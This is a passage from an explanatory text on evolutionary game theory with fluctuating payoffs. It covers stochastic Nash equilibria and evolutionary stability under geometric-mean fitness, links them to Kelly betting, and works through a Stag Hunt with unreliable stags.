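Li and colleagues used the invasion test to define an equilibrium as well, in work that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal Chaos, Solitons and Fractals in 2025. A strategy R is a stochastic Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself by geometric mean payoff. Writing GM for the geometric mean over generations, this means that

GM of w(M, R) ≤ GM of w(R, R) for every strategy M

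The equilibrium is strong if every other strategy does strictly worse against R, and weak if all strategies do equally well. The classical and stochastic definitions correspond as follows:

| | Constant payoffs | Fluctuating payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of payoff against the resident | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean within a generation, geometric mean across generations |
| Best reply to itself | Nash equilibrium | Stochastic Nash equilibrium |
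| Every other strategy does worse | Strict Nash equilibrium | Strong stochastic Nash equilibrium |
| Resists rare mutants | ESS | SES |
| Condition if a mutant ties against the resident | The resident earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself | The same comparison, after dividing each payoff by the residents' payoff against one another in that generation |

If the payoffs never change, the definitions in the right-hand column reduce to the classical ones. This is because the geometric mean of a constant is the constant itself, and dividing both sides of a comparison by the same positive constant doesn't change the result.

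A strong stochastic Nash equilibrium is always SES, because every rare mutant has a lower geometric mean payoff than the residents and loses ground in the long run. An SES strategy is always a stochastic Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some mutant would have a higher geometric mean payoff against it and would increase from any starting share, however small. Li and colleagues write this as a chain:

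strong stochastic Nash equilibrium ⇒ SES ⇒ stochastic Nash equilibrium

Neither arrow works in reverse, because a weak equilibrium may or may not be SES.

Under constant payoffs, the two pure strategies tie at every mixed Nash equilibrium, but weak equilibria need unusual conditions when payoffs fluctuate. Li and colleagues proved that in a game with two pure strategies, all strategies have the same geometric mean payoff against R only if both pure strategies earn the same against R in every environment, not just on average. If they differ in even one environment that occurs with positive probability, R has exactly one best reply, which may be a mixture that does better than either pure strategy. Every stochastic Nash equilibrium in such a game is therefore either strong or weak.

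### Breaking ties

At a weak equilibrium, all strategies earn the same payoff Wₜ against residents in generation t, although Wₜ can vary from generation to generation. Mutants can then gain or lose only through encounters with other mutants, which make up a share q of all encounters. In one generation, the logarithm of the mutant-to-resident ratio changes by approximately

q × [wₜ(M, M) − wₜ(R, M)] / Wₜ

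This change is tiny when mutants are rare. The cost of variance is proportional to q², so it becomes negligible compared with the average change, which is proportional to q. Haldane and Jayakar's rare recessive gene followed the arithmetic mean for the same reason. The resident strategy R therefore resists M if

arithmetic mean of w(R, M)/W > arithmetic mean of w(M, M)/W

Maynard Smith's condition for ties makes the same comparison without dividing by W. Dividing by W gives the same difference in offspring more weight in a lean generation than in a rich one. Li and colleagues also showed that the difference between the two sides is proportional to (r − m)², the squared distance between the strategies, so its sign is the same for every mutant.

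When only the background payoff fluctuates, every entry of the payoff matrix changes by the same amount, so strategies that tie in one environment tie in all of them. In the Hawk-Dove game, if V is fixed at 1 and the background payoff is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, every strategy earns 0.67 or 1.67 against residents that play Hawk two thirds of the time. In both environments, a resident earns 0.083 more against an always-Hawk mutant than another such mutant does. The mixture is therefore a weak stochastic Nash equilibrium that is also SES.

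When only the background payoff fluctuates, the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is also a weak stochastic Nash equilibrium, but it is not SES because mutants that always hunt stag can still invade it.

Dividing by W can change which strategy counts as a best reply if mutants do better than residents in some environments and worse in others. Li and colleagues analyse a family of games in which this happens. In a simple case, two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions. If they choose the same action, each earns 1.8 in a good generation (probability 0.6) or 0.2 in a bad one (probability 0.4). Against residents that choose each action half the time, every strategy earns 1.4 in a good generation and 0.6 in a bad one.

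A mutant that always chooses the first action earns 1.8 in good generations and 0.2 in bad ones when it meets another such mutant, while a resident that meets the mutant earns 1.4 or 0.6. The arithmetic means are 1.16 for the mutant and 1.08 for the resident, so the half-and-half mixture fails the classical ESS condition and would be unstable if payoffs were constant at their means. Dividing the payoffs by 1.4 in good generations and 0.6 in bad ones gives averages of 0.90 for the mutant and 1 for the resident, so the mixture is SES when payoffs fluctuate.

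## Why can a mixed strategy be strictly better than every pure one?

The mutant that earns 5 or 0.5 with equal probability dies out against residents that earn 2 in every generation. Suppose another mutant takes the risky option with probability one third and otherwise behaves like a resident. In every generation about a third of its carriers take the risk, so the carriers average (5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 3 in a good generation and (0.5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.5 in a bad one. Their geometric mean payoff is √4.5 ≈ 2.12, so they gain about 6 per cent per generation on the residents and can invade.

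| Probability of taking the risk | Good generation | Bad generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.58 |

Any mutant that takes the risk with a probability between zero and two thirds can invade.

The advantage depends on carriers drawing independently, which keeps some of them on the safe option in every bad generation. If one shared random draw decided for all of them, so that they all took the risk in a third of generations and none did in the rest, their geometric mean would be only 1.85.

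### A curve instead of a straight line

Let w₁ and w₂ be the payoffs of the two pure strategies against a given population in one generation, averaged over opponents. A mutant that plays strategy 1 with probability m earns w₂ + m(w₁ − w₂) in that generation. Its arithmetic mean payoff over generations is a straight line in m, as it is when payoffs are constant. Its long-run growth rate is

L(m) = E ln[w₂ + m(w₁ − w₂)]

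Li and colleagues differentiate this twice:

L′(m) = E[(w₁ − w₂) / (w₂ + m(w₁ − w₂))]

L″(m) = −E[(w₁ − w₂)² / (w₂ + m(w₁ − w₂))²]

The second derivative is minus the average of a square, so it is never positive. It is zero only if the two pure strategies earn the same in every environment. Otherwise L is strictly concave: its slope keeps falling as m increases, and it has a single highest point. This is why the best reply is unique. The slopes at the two ends show where it lies:

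- If L′(0) ≤ 0, the best reply is never to play strategy 1.
- If L′(1) ≥ 0, the best reply is always to play strategy 1.
- If L′(0) > 0 and L′(1) < 0, the best reply is the mixture at which L′(m) = 0.

In the example, taking the risk adds 3 to a carrier's payoff in a good generation and subtracts 1.5 in a bad one. The first-order condition is therefore

½ × 3/(2 + 3m) − ½ × 1.5/(2 − 1.5m) = 0

and its solution is m = 1/3. At that point the carriers average 3 in good generations and 1.5 in bad ones, so a small increase in risk-taking would raise the first figure by the same percentage as it lowered the second.

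The geometric mean changes little near its maximum, so selection between mixtures close to the best one is weak. A mutant that takes the risk 30 per cent of the time has a geometric mean only 0.06 per cent below the best. Chance can easily outweigh this difference in a small population.

### When does a pure strategy resist every mixture?

At m = 0 the slope simplifies to

L′(0) = E(w₁/w₂) − 1

The first term is the mean payoff ratio: strategy 1's payoff divided by strategy 2's payoff in the same environment, averaged over environments. Pure strategy 2 is a best reply exactly when this ratio is at most 1. If the whole population already plays strategy 2, the same condition decides whether it resists all mixtures. In the notation of the payoff matrix, Li and colleagues give the conditions as

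strategy 1 resists if E(a₂₁/a₁₁) ≤ 1

strategy 2 resists if E(a₁₂/a₂₂) ≤ 1

unless the two strategies tie in every environment.

This requirement is stricter than having the higher geometric mean. The geometric mean of the ratio w₁/w₂ equals the ratio of the two geometric means, and it never exceeds the arithmetic mean of w₁/w₂. So if the arithmetic mean of this ratio is at most 1, strategy 2 has at least as high a geometric mean as strategy 1, but the reverse does not hold. In the example, the ratio of the risky payoff to the safe one is 2.5 or 0.25. Its geometric mean is 0.79, so the safe strategy beats the purely risky one, but its arithmetic mean is 1.375, so some mixtures of the two beat the safe strategy.

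An arithmetic mean reappears because a mutant can take the risk with a very small probability. Its payoff then changes only slightly in each generation, and the effects of small changes nearly add up, as they did for Haldane and Jayakar's rare recessive gene. If the mutant takes the risk one time in a hundred, its payoff changes by +1.5 per cent or −0.75 per cent. It gains about 0.37 per cent per generation, close to one hundredth of the 37.5 per cent by which the mean ratio exceeds 1.

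The gap between the two requirements can be wide. Keep the risky payoffs at 5 and 0.5, and vary the steady payoff of the safe option:

| Steady payoff | Better pure strategy | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.91 | Risky | Always take the risk |
| 0.91 to 1.58 | Risky | A mixture |
| 1.58 to 2.75 | Safe | A mixture |
| Above 2.75 | Safe | Never take the risk |

The boundary at 1.58 is the geometric mean of the risky payoffs, 5 and 0.5. The boundary at 2.75 is their arithmetic mean, and the one at 0.91 is their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). The arithmetic mean appears because the safe payoff is constant and so factors out of the average. The safe strategy therefore resists every mixture only if it earns at least as much as the risky one does on average.

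A pure strategy that is worse by both averages can still belong in the best mixture, because it may do well in the years when the other strategy does badly. Suppose strategy 1 earns 2.5 in dry years and 0.5 in wet ones, while strategy 2 earns 1 in dry years and 4 in wet ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Strategy 1 has an arithmetic mean of 1.5, against 2.5 for strategy 2, and a geometric mean of 1.12, against 2. But the ratio of strategy 1's payoff to strategy 2's is 2.5 in dry years and 0.125 in wet ones. These ratios average 1.31, which is above 1, so adding a little of strategy 1 to strategy 2 raises the geometric mean. The best reply is to play strategy 1 about 24 per cent of the time, which gives a geometric mean of 2.07.

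### Relative payoffs replace the indifference rule

Under constant payoffs, all the pure strategies used in a mixed best reply have the same payoff. This indifference rule fails when payoffs fluctuate. The one-third mixture uses a risky strategy and a safe one that differ in both their arithmetic means (2.75 and 2) and their geometric means (1.58 and 2).

However, both pure strategies' payoffs relative to the mixture average exactly 1. The mixture earns 3 or 1.5, so the risky strategy earns 5/3 or 1/3 as much, and the safe one earns 2/3 or 4/3 as much.

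The rule holds for any number of strategies and environments. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, cites McNamara's 1995 theorem that, if every mixture can arise by mutation, a strategy is optimal if and only if no alternative's payoff relative to it has an arithmetic mean above 1.

Grafen interprets this as a statement about individuals. One offspring in a population of ten makes up a tenth of the next generation, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million make up only a thousandth. An offspring is therefore worth more when others leave few. Biologists had described some carriers of a mixed strategy as "coin-flipping altruists", because these carriers seemed to accept a worse option to benefit their relatives. Grafen replies that all carriers do equally well when their offspring are measured relative to the population.

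This reading is sound, but equal relative averages do not make strategies equally successful. The ratio of the safe strategy's payoff to that of the one-third mixture averages 1, yet the safe strategy loses about 6 per cent per generation to the mixture, because its relative growth follows the geometric mean of that ratio. Grafen overlooks this when he infers from equal averages that a group of strategies in one of his examples are neutral, meaning that selection favours none of them. His conclusion is right, but it holds because the strategies earn the same in every environment.

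### The same condition in betting

The same mathematics applies to a gambler who reinvests winnings. The gambler's capital corresponds to the number of carriers of a strategy, and the fraction of capital placed on each bet corresponds to the probability of playing each pure strategy.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips that are right with probability q and can bet on them at even odds. Betting everything each time maximises expected capital but leads to certain ruin if the gambler continues indefinitely. If the gambler bets a fraction f instead, the long-run growth rate is

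q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 2q − 1. With tips that are right 60 per cent of the time, the best fraction is one fifth, and the capital grows by about 2 per cent per bet.

Kelly stressed that logarithms matter because they add up over repeated bets, not because of how much the gambler values money. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest the winnings should maximise expected winnings instead.

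He also derived a version of the mean payoff ratio test. When a racetrack keeps part of the stakes, the gambler should bet nothing if every bet returns less than a dollar on average per dollar staked. A dollar kept as cash always returns one dollar, so a bet's average return is its mean payoff ratio to cash. If at least one bet returns more than a dollar on average, the best plan may also include bets that lose money on average, just as the best mixture above includes a strategy that is worse by both averages.

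Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the analysis to a wide class of repeated bets. The best plan generally spreads money over several bets instead of backing the one with the highest expected return. Breiman also proved that any rival plan's return, divided by the best plan's return in the same round, averages at most 1. To prove this, he considered moving a small fraction of the capital from the best plan to the rival. The move cannot increase the average logarithm of the return, and letting the fraction shrink to zero gives the bound on the average ratio.

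Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, show that for investments the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Because the average logarithm is concave, a portfolio that no small change can improve is the best overall. Hsieh (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Frequency-Based Kelly Optimal Portfolio*, shows that putting everything into one asset is optimal if and only if the ratio of every other asset's return to that asset's return has a mean of at most 1. This is also the condition for a pure strategy to resist all mixtures. Whether it holds does not depend on how many periods the investor waits before rebalancing, because the mean ratio over n independent periods is the one-period mean ratio raised to the power n.

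Kelly's best-known rule is that, in a horse race without a track take, a gambler should divide the capital among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning, whatever the odds. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) applies the rule to organisms, so a well-adapted population would produce each type as often as the environment that suits it occurs. But the rule applies to populations only in a special case, because the horse race corresponds to a world in which only one type can grow in each environment, as *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains.

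The best mixture is different when types can survive in the wrong environment. *The fitness value of information* analyses two types and two environments, each of which suits one type. Suppose an individual earns 1 in the environment that suits it and 0.5 in the other. If the first environment occurs 60 per cent of the time, the best strategy produces the first type 80 per cent of the time, rather than 60. If it occurs more than two thirds of the time, the best strategy produces only the first type, because a mismatch reduces the payoff too little to justify hedging.

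The comparison with betting is also limited because Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, whereas payoffs in a game depend on what the rest of the population plays. The betting formulas therefore give the best reply to a particular population, and that reply changes with the population.

### A Stag Hunt in which the stags sometimes fail to appear

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the payoff matrix

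| | against strategy 1 | against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | μ + a | μ + a |
| **Strategy 2** | μ | μ + ξ |

In their simulations, a = 4 and μ = 0.01. The random payoff ξ is 10 in a good generation and 0 in a bad one. Let good generations have probability 0.9.

One can read this as a Stag Hunt. Strategy 1 is to hunt hare, which earns 4.01 whatever the partner does. Strategy 2 is to hunt stag, which earns 10.01 if the partner also hunts stag and the generation is good, and 0.01 otherwise.

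In a population that hunts only stag, the arithmetic mean payoffs are about 9.0 for stag and 4.0 for hare. The classical best reply is therefore always to hunt stag. The geometric means lead to a different answer:

| Probability of hunting hare | Good generation | Bad generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.01 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
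| 1/6 | 9.01 | 0.68 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 1/2 | 7.01 | 2.01 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The best reply is to hunt hare about one time in six. Even hunting hare one time in a hundred raises the geometric mean by 17 per cent over pure stag hunting, because it multiplies the payoff in bad generations by five and reduces the payoff in good ones by less than 1 per cent. Approximating the geometric mean by subtracting half the variance divided by the mean from the arithmetic mean gives 8.5 for pure stag hunting instead of 5.0, and would make never hunting hare look best.

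Pure stag hunting has a higher geometric mean than pure hare hunting, but it fails the mean payoff ratio test by a wide margin. The ratio of the hare payoff to the stag payoff is 0.4 in good generations and 401 in bad ones, for an average of about 40. If p is the probability of a good generation, stag hunting resists all mixtures only if

p ≥ a(μ + b) / [b(μ + a)]

where b is the value of ξ in a good generation, here 10. The threshold is about 0.9985, or no more than one bad generation in about 670. To have a higher geometric mean than hare hunting, stag hunting needs only p above about 0.87. In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues write that pure stag hunting cannot resist at all, but this is strictly true only in the limit where μ shrinks to zero.

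### The best-reply curve

Now let v be the share of hare hunting in the population's play. A stag hunter finds a willing partner with probability 1 − v, so its average payoff in a good generation falls to 10(1 − v) when μ is close to zero. A mutant that hunts hare with probability m then earns

good generation: 10(1 − v) − m(6 − 10v)

bad generation: 4m

The term 6 − 10v is the advantage of stag over hare in a good generation. While it is positive, the average logarithm is highest where

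0.1/m = 0.9(6 − 10v) / [10(1 − v) − m(6 − 10v)]

The left side is the proportional benefit of a little more hare hunting in bad generations, weighted by their probability. The right side is its proportional cost in good ones. Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in m gives

m = (1 − v) / (6 − 10v)

In a population that hunts only stag, v = 0 and m = 1/6. The exact value with μ = 0.01 is 0.165. As hare hunting becomes more common, stag hunting pays less and the best reply shifts towards hare:

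| Population's share of hare hunting | Stag payoff in a good generation | Classical best reply | Geometric best reply: probability of hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Always stag | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | Always stag | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 6 | Always stag | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Always stag | 0.50 |
| 5/9 | 4.4 | Any strategy | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | Always hare | 1 |

The formula reaches 1 at v = 5/9. Above that, it no longer gives a probability, and the best reply is to always hunt hare. The classical best reply switches from stag to hare at the same point because, with a constant hare payoff, the mean payoff ratio test for hare hunting reduces to comparing the arithmetic means, 9(1 − v) and 4. Below 5/9, the classical best reply switches abruptly to pure stag hunting, while the geometric best reply changes continuously and can therefore equal the population's own mixture, as an equilibrium requires.

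## Which equilibria appear, and which disappear?

At a stochastic Nash equilibrium, the best reply by geometric mean payoff is the mixture the population already plays. On a plot of the best reply m against the population's mixture v, the equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal m = v.

### Why there is always at least one

Li and colleagues prove that every game with two pure strategies has at least one such point. In most games, the two pure strategies earn different payoffs against any population in at least one environment. A mutant's long-run growth rate then has a single peak, so there is exactly one best reply. This best reply changes continuously with the population, because a jump would require two separate peaks of equal height.

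Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve is on or above the diagonal at v = 0 and on or below it at v = 1. The curve is continuous, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The equilibrium there is strong because the best reply is unique.

The argument fails if some mixture makes both pure strategies earn the same payoff in every environment, because every strategy is then a best reply to that mixture. But the mixture is then a weak equilibrium, so the game still has at least one equilibrium.

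The classical mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt with unreliable stags, by contrast, is at 5/9, exactly where the classical best reply jumps.

### Solving the Stag Hunt

When good generations have probability 0.9, the geometric best reply in this game is m = (1 − v)/(6 − 10v), as long as v is below 5/9. Setting m equal to v gives

10v² − 7v + 1 = 0

with solutions v = 0.2 and v = 0.5. Always hunting hare, v = 1, is also an equilibrium. The classical equilibria, calculated from mean payoffs, are 0, 5/9 and 1. Only pure hare hunting is on both lists.

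These solutions treat μ, the small payoff that a stag hunter gets in a bad generation, as negligible. With μ = 0.01, the lower solution is 0.197 and the upper one is still 0.500 to three decimals. The geometric mean payoffs against the two mixed populations, with μ = 0.01, are:

| Mutant's probability of hunting hare | Against residents at 0.2 | Against residents at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 | 2.69 |
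| 0.2 | **5.79** | 4.03 |
| 0.5 | 5.39 | **4.16** |
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

Each of these two mixed equilibria does better against itself than the alternatives do against it. A classical game with two strategies cannot have a mixed equilibrium with this property.

Li and colleagues checked the result with simulations, which their 2025 review describes. Each run started with a population that all played one strategy. In every generation, a mutant with a randomly chosen strategy appeared with probability 0.01, at a starting share of 0.001. The program removed any strategy whose share fell below 0.0005. After 10,000 generations, and so about 100 mutants, they recorded the share of the population still playing the original strategy and averaged it over 100 runs. They repeated this for different starting strategies and probabilities of a good generation. The strategies that persisted matched the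 predicted equilibria.

### How noise creates equilibria and then removes them

For general values of the hare payoff a, the good-generation stag payoff b and the probability p of a good generation, the two mixed equilibria exist only if

p ≥ (2√(ab) − a)/b

again with μ negligible. For a = 4 and b = 10, the threshold is about 0.865. Below it, always hunting hare is the only equilibrium. By mean payoffs, pure stag hunting is an equilibrium whenever p is above 0.4, so between 0.4 and 0.865 the classical theory predicts an equilibrium that fluctuations remove altogether.

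Li and colleagues call the two mixed equilibria noise-induced, and write that such a pair can emerge as noise increases. Their example doesn't show this directly. Raising p from 0.865 to 0.9 increases the mean stag payoff and reduces its variance, so the pair appears as noise falls. To see the effect of noise alone, one can solve their equation with the mean stag payoff fixed at 9 and only the spread changing:

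| Probability of a good generation | Stag payoff in a good generation | Standard deviation | Equilibrium shares of hare hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0, 0.56, 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.47 | 2.1 | 0.09, 0.53, 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.20, 0.50, 1 |
| 0.86 | 10.47 | 3.6 | 0.32, 0.44, 1 |
| 0.8 | 11.25 | 4.5 | 1 |

A little noise turns the pure stag-hunting equilibrium into a mixture with some hare hunting, and turns the classical tie at 0.56 into a strong equilibrium. More noise brings these two mixed equilibria closer together until they merge at a standard deviation of 3.75, beyond which neither exists. They are "noise-induced" in the sense that neither strong mixture exists without noise.

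Pure stag hunting is an equilibrium only above the earlier threshold of about 0.9985 for μ = 0.01. The threshold is 0.985 for μ = 0.1 and 0.99985 for μ = 0.001. It reaches 1 only in the limit as μ approaches 0, so the 2025 review is right to rule out this equilibrium only in that limit. In a bad generation, a hare hunter earns (μ + 4)/μ times as much as a stag hunter. This ratio grows as μ shrinks, so rarer bad generations are enough to favor some hare hunting.

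As p rises towards the threshold, the lower mixed equilibrium falls to zero. Above the threshold, pure stag hunting replaces it, and the equilibria are 0, about 0.6 and 1. The game therefore never has two pure and two mixed equilibria at once.

### Can evolution reach them?

The simulations don't show whether a population would reach these equilibria, because each run started with everyone already playing the strategy under test. According to *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), earlier studies of bet-hedging (giving up some average reproduction for steadier reproduction) had likewise not examined which strategy evolution would select.

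Suppose mutants differ only slightly from the residents, and each successful mutant replaces them before the next one appears. *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games* (Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues, 2001) reviews the theory of evolution by such small steps. Because a mutant's growth rate has a single peak, at the best reply, the mutants that can invade are those slightly closer to the best reply than the residents are. The population therefore moves up where the best-reply curve is above the diagonal and down where it is below.

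An equilibrium attracts nearby populations if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, which means that its slope there is less than 1. Li and colleagues don't calculate this slope, but it follows from the formula for the curve:

slope = 4/(6 − 10v)²

Small steps lead to the equilibrium at v = 0.2, because the slope there is 0.25, and away from the one at v = 0.5, where the slope is 4. If the residents hunt hare 48 per cent of the time, the best reply is 43 per cent, and the population moves down to 0.2. If they do so 52 per cent of the time, the best reply is 60 per cent, and the population moves up to pure hare hunting.

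Hunting stag has a higher payoff when others do it too. A small shift towards stag in the population makes the best reply shift even further towards stag, and the same holds for hare. The mixture at 0.5 separates the two outcomes, much as 5/9 does in the classical game, but rare mutants can invade at 5/9 and not at 0.5.

Even so, a population at 0.5 resists mutants only while they are a small share of it. When mutants with a slightly different mixture make up a share q, they shift the population's average, and the best reply moves four times as far. The mutants gain the advantage once the best reply is more than halfway from the residents' strategy to theirs, which happens when q exceeds about one eighth. At 0.2, the same calculation gives a threshold above 1, so such mutants are at a disadvantage however common they are.

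Meszéna and colleagues use "Garden of Eden" for an equilibrium that resists invasion but that small evolutionary steps lead away from. A mixed equilibrium in a classical game with constant payoffs cannot be one, because if it is an ESS, small steps always lead to it. They note that this classical result depends on payoffs being linear, and that fluctuations between generations make them nonlinear.

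A large mutation could still take a population to 0.5. For example, a mutant that hunts hare half the time can take over a population that hunts it 1 per cent of the time. But if mutations are mostly small, populations should end up near 0.2 or at 1, depending on where they started.

Such cases also arise outside the Stag Hunt. *Life histories with lottery competition in a stochastic environment* (1995) models organisms that compete for a limited number of living sites in a fluctuating environment. The established strategy affects how many sites are free, and therefore how well a newcomer grows. The model can have several evolutionarily stable strategies, and the outcome depends on the population's history. Meszéna and colleagues cite the model as an example of a Garden of Eden.

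### When do the strategies tie in every environment?

Li and colleagues show that a mixture is a weak equilibrium only if the advantages of the two pure strategies stay in a fixed proportion. Write aᵢⱼ for what pure strategy i earns against pure strategy j. Then there must be a positive number k such that, in every environment,

a₁₁ − a₂₁ = k(a₂₂ − a₁₂)

The weak equilibrium is to play strategy 1 with probability 1/(1 + k). A pure strategy can also be a weak equilibrium if the other strategy always earns the same against it.

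Most fluctuations break this proportion. In *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, Dieckmann and Metz (2006) studied a Hawk-Dove game in which the value of the resource is either V(1 + c) or V/(1 + c), with equal probability. When c = 0, every strategy ties at the mixed equilibrium. For any c above zero, the ties disappear and small evolutionary steps lead to a single mixed strategy.

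The same happens in the earlier Hawk-Dove example, where V is 0.5 or 1.5 and rare Doves can invade the classical two-thirds mixture. The mixture that is its own best reply plays Hawk with probability about 0.60. Always-Hawk mutants lose about 0.3 per cent per generation against residents that play this mixture, and always-Dove mutants lose about 0.7 per cent. In the classical game, both would do as well as the residents.

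Dieckmann and Metz argue that only the features of a game that survive small changes to the model are likely to matter in biology. By that standard, weak equilibria deserve less attention than strong ones. A fluctuating background payoff is the natural exception, because it preserves every tie between payoffs.

Other small changes to a game can turn a mixed equilibrium into a branching point, where a population first evolves towards a mixture and then splits into two diverging types. Dieckmann and Metz found that this could happen when Hawks and Doves differ in how often they get into contests. Shared fluctuations alone can't have this effect in a two-strategy game, because a branching point has to be a minimum of the mutants' growth rate, and under fluctuating payoffs that rate curves downwards everywhere unless the strategies tie.

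### What decides whether a tie is stable?

Whether a weak equilibrium is SES depends on the rare encounters among mutants. Li and colleagues reduce the question to the sign of one number:

D = E[(a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂)² / (a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁)]

At a weak equilibrium this simplifies to

D = E[(a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁) / W]

where W is what everyone earns against the residents in that environment. The numerator measures how much better players do when their actions match than when they differ. If D is negative, matching pays less on average, relative to what everyone else earns, and the equilibrium is SES. If D is positive, mutants that favour one action gain from meeting each other and can invade.

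Consider the matrix

| | against strategy 1 | against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 + η | 2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 2 | 2 + η |

where η is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Against residents that play each strategy half the time, everyone earns 2.5 when η = 1 and 1.5 when η = −1, so the half-and-half mixture is a weak equilibrium. The numerator of D is 2η, which gives

D = p × 2/2.5 − (1 − p) × 2/1.5

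This is negative when p is below 0.625. The threshold for arithmetic mean payoffs is 0.5, above which the average of 2η is positive. Between 0.5 and 0.625, matching has the higher arithmetic mean payoff, but its losses come in generations with low payoffs, which count for more in the geometric mean.

The equilibria on either side of the mixture change as well:

| Probability that η = 1 | Constant payoffs at their means | Fluctuating payoffs |
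|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/2 stable | 1/2 stable |
| 0.6 | 0 and 1 stable, 1/2 unstable | 1/2 stable |
| 0.7 | 0 and 1 stable, 1/2 unstable | 0.11 and 0.89 stable, 1/2 unstable |
| 0.8 | 0 and 1 stable, 1/2 unstable | 0 and 1 stable, 1/2 unstable |

The numbers are probabilities of playing strategy 1, and "stable" means ESS in the middle column and SES in the right column. At p = 0.6, the fluctuations eliminate both pure equilibria and stabilise the mixture between them. Two strong mixed equilibria move away from the centre as p rises above 0.625, reaching the pure strategies at p = 0.75.

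Li and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If D is positive at a weak mixed equilibrium, there is at least one strong equilibrium on each side of it. Just below the weak equilibrium, the best reply is to play strategy 1 with probability zero, so the curve is below the diagonal. At v = 0 the curve is on or above the diagonal, so it must meet the diagonal between v = 0 and the weak equilibrium. The same argument applies on the other side, with above and below swapped.

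The borderline case D = 0 can produce an even less familiar result. Suppose strategy 1 earns 3 + η against itself and 1 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 3 against strategy 1 and 1 + η against itself. Let η be 0.8 with probability 0.6 and −0.8 with probability 0.4. Both pure strategies are strict equilibria under arithmetic mean payoffs.

Against a population of pure strategy 1, a mutant that plays strategy 1 with probability m earns 3 + mη. This is a Kelly bet in which the gambler stakes a fraction 0.8m/3 of the capital at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The best stake is one fifth of the capital, so the best m is 0.75. Against a population of pure strategy 2, the mutant earns 1 + (1 − m)η and stakes 0.8(1 − m), so the best m is again 0.75. The best m is the same against every other population except the half-and-half mixture, against which all strategies tie. Playing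 strategy 1 three quarters of the time is therefore a best reply whatever the others do. With constant payoffs, a mixture could have this property only if the two pure strategies always earned the same.

### Differences from classical equilibria

All of the following are possible in a game with two pure strategies and fluctuating payoffs. None is possible with constant payoffs, unless the two strategies always earn the same.

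| Property | Why constant payoffs rule it out | Example with fluctuating payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed equilibrium at which every other strategy does worse | All strategies tie at a mixed equilibrium | Stag Hunt, 0.2 |
| Two or more mixed equilibria | Two straight payoff lines cross at most once | Stag Hunt, 0.2 and 0.5 |
| A mixture that resists invasion in the same game as another strategy that does | A mixed ESS is the only ESS | Stag Hunt, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 |
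| A mixture that resists rare mutants but repels small steps | Small steps always lead to a mixed ESS | Stag Hunt, 0.5 |
| A mixture that resists invasion although matching pays more than differing on average | Mutants that favour one action gain from meeting each other | Matching game, 1/2 when p is between 0.5 and 0.625 |
| A mixture that is a best reply to every population | A mixture is a best reply only where the pure strategies tie | Game with D = 0, 0.75 |

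## Is this only expected utility with logarithmic payoffs?

Fluctuating payoffs change the equilibria because long-run growth depends on average logarithms. This raises the question of whether the classical theory would still work if each payoff in the matrix were replaced with its logarithm. Economists already have a theory of this form, called expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. A person whose utility is the logarithm of the outcome values a gamble at its geometric mean.

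The proposal works when all carriers of a strategy earn the same payoff in each generation. If they all earn 9 or all earn 1, with equal probability, their long-run growth factor is 3, which is also the gamble's certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility. Okasha shows that whenever all risk is shared, individuals who maximise the expected logarithm of their own offspring number make the choices that selection favours. Some authors, including Stearns, saw this as an evolutionary basis for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Okasha objects that the proposal fails once individual risk is added.

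### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The logarithm applies to a strategy's average payoff in each generation, not to each individual's payoff. Suppose that in every generation half of all encounters give a payoff of 1 and half give 3. The strategy's average payoff is then 2, so the number of its carriers doubles each generation. An individual with logarithmic utility over single encounters would value the same prospect at √3 ≈ 1.73 and prefer a sure 1.8. But after ten generations, carriers who take the sure 1.8 have multiplied about 357-fold, while those who take the risk have multiplied 1,024-fold.

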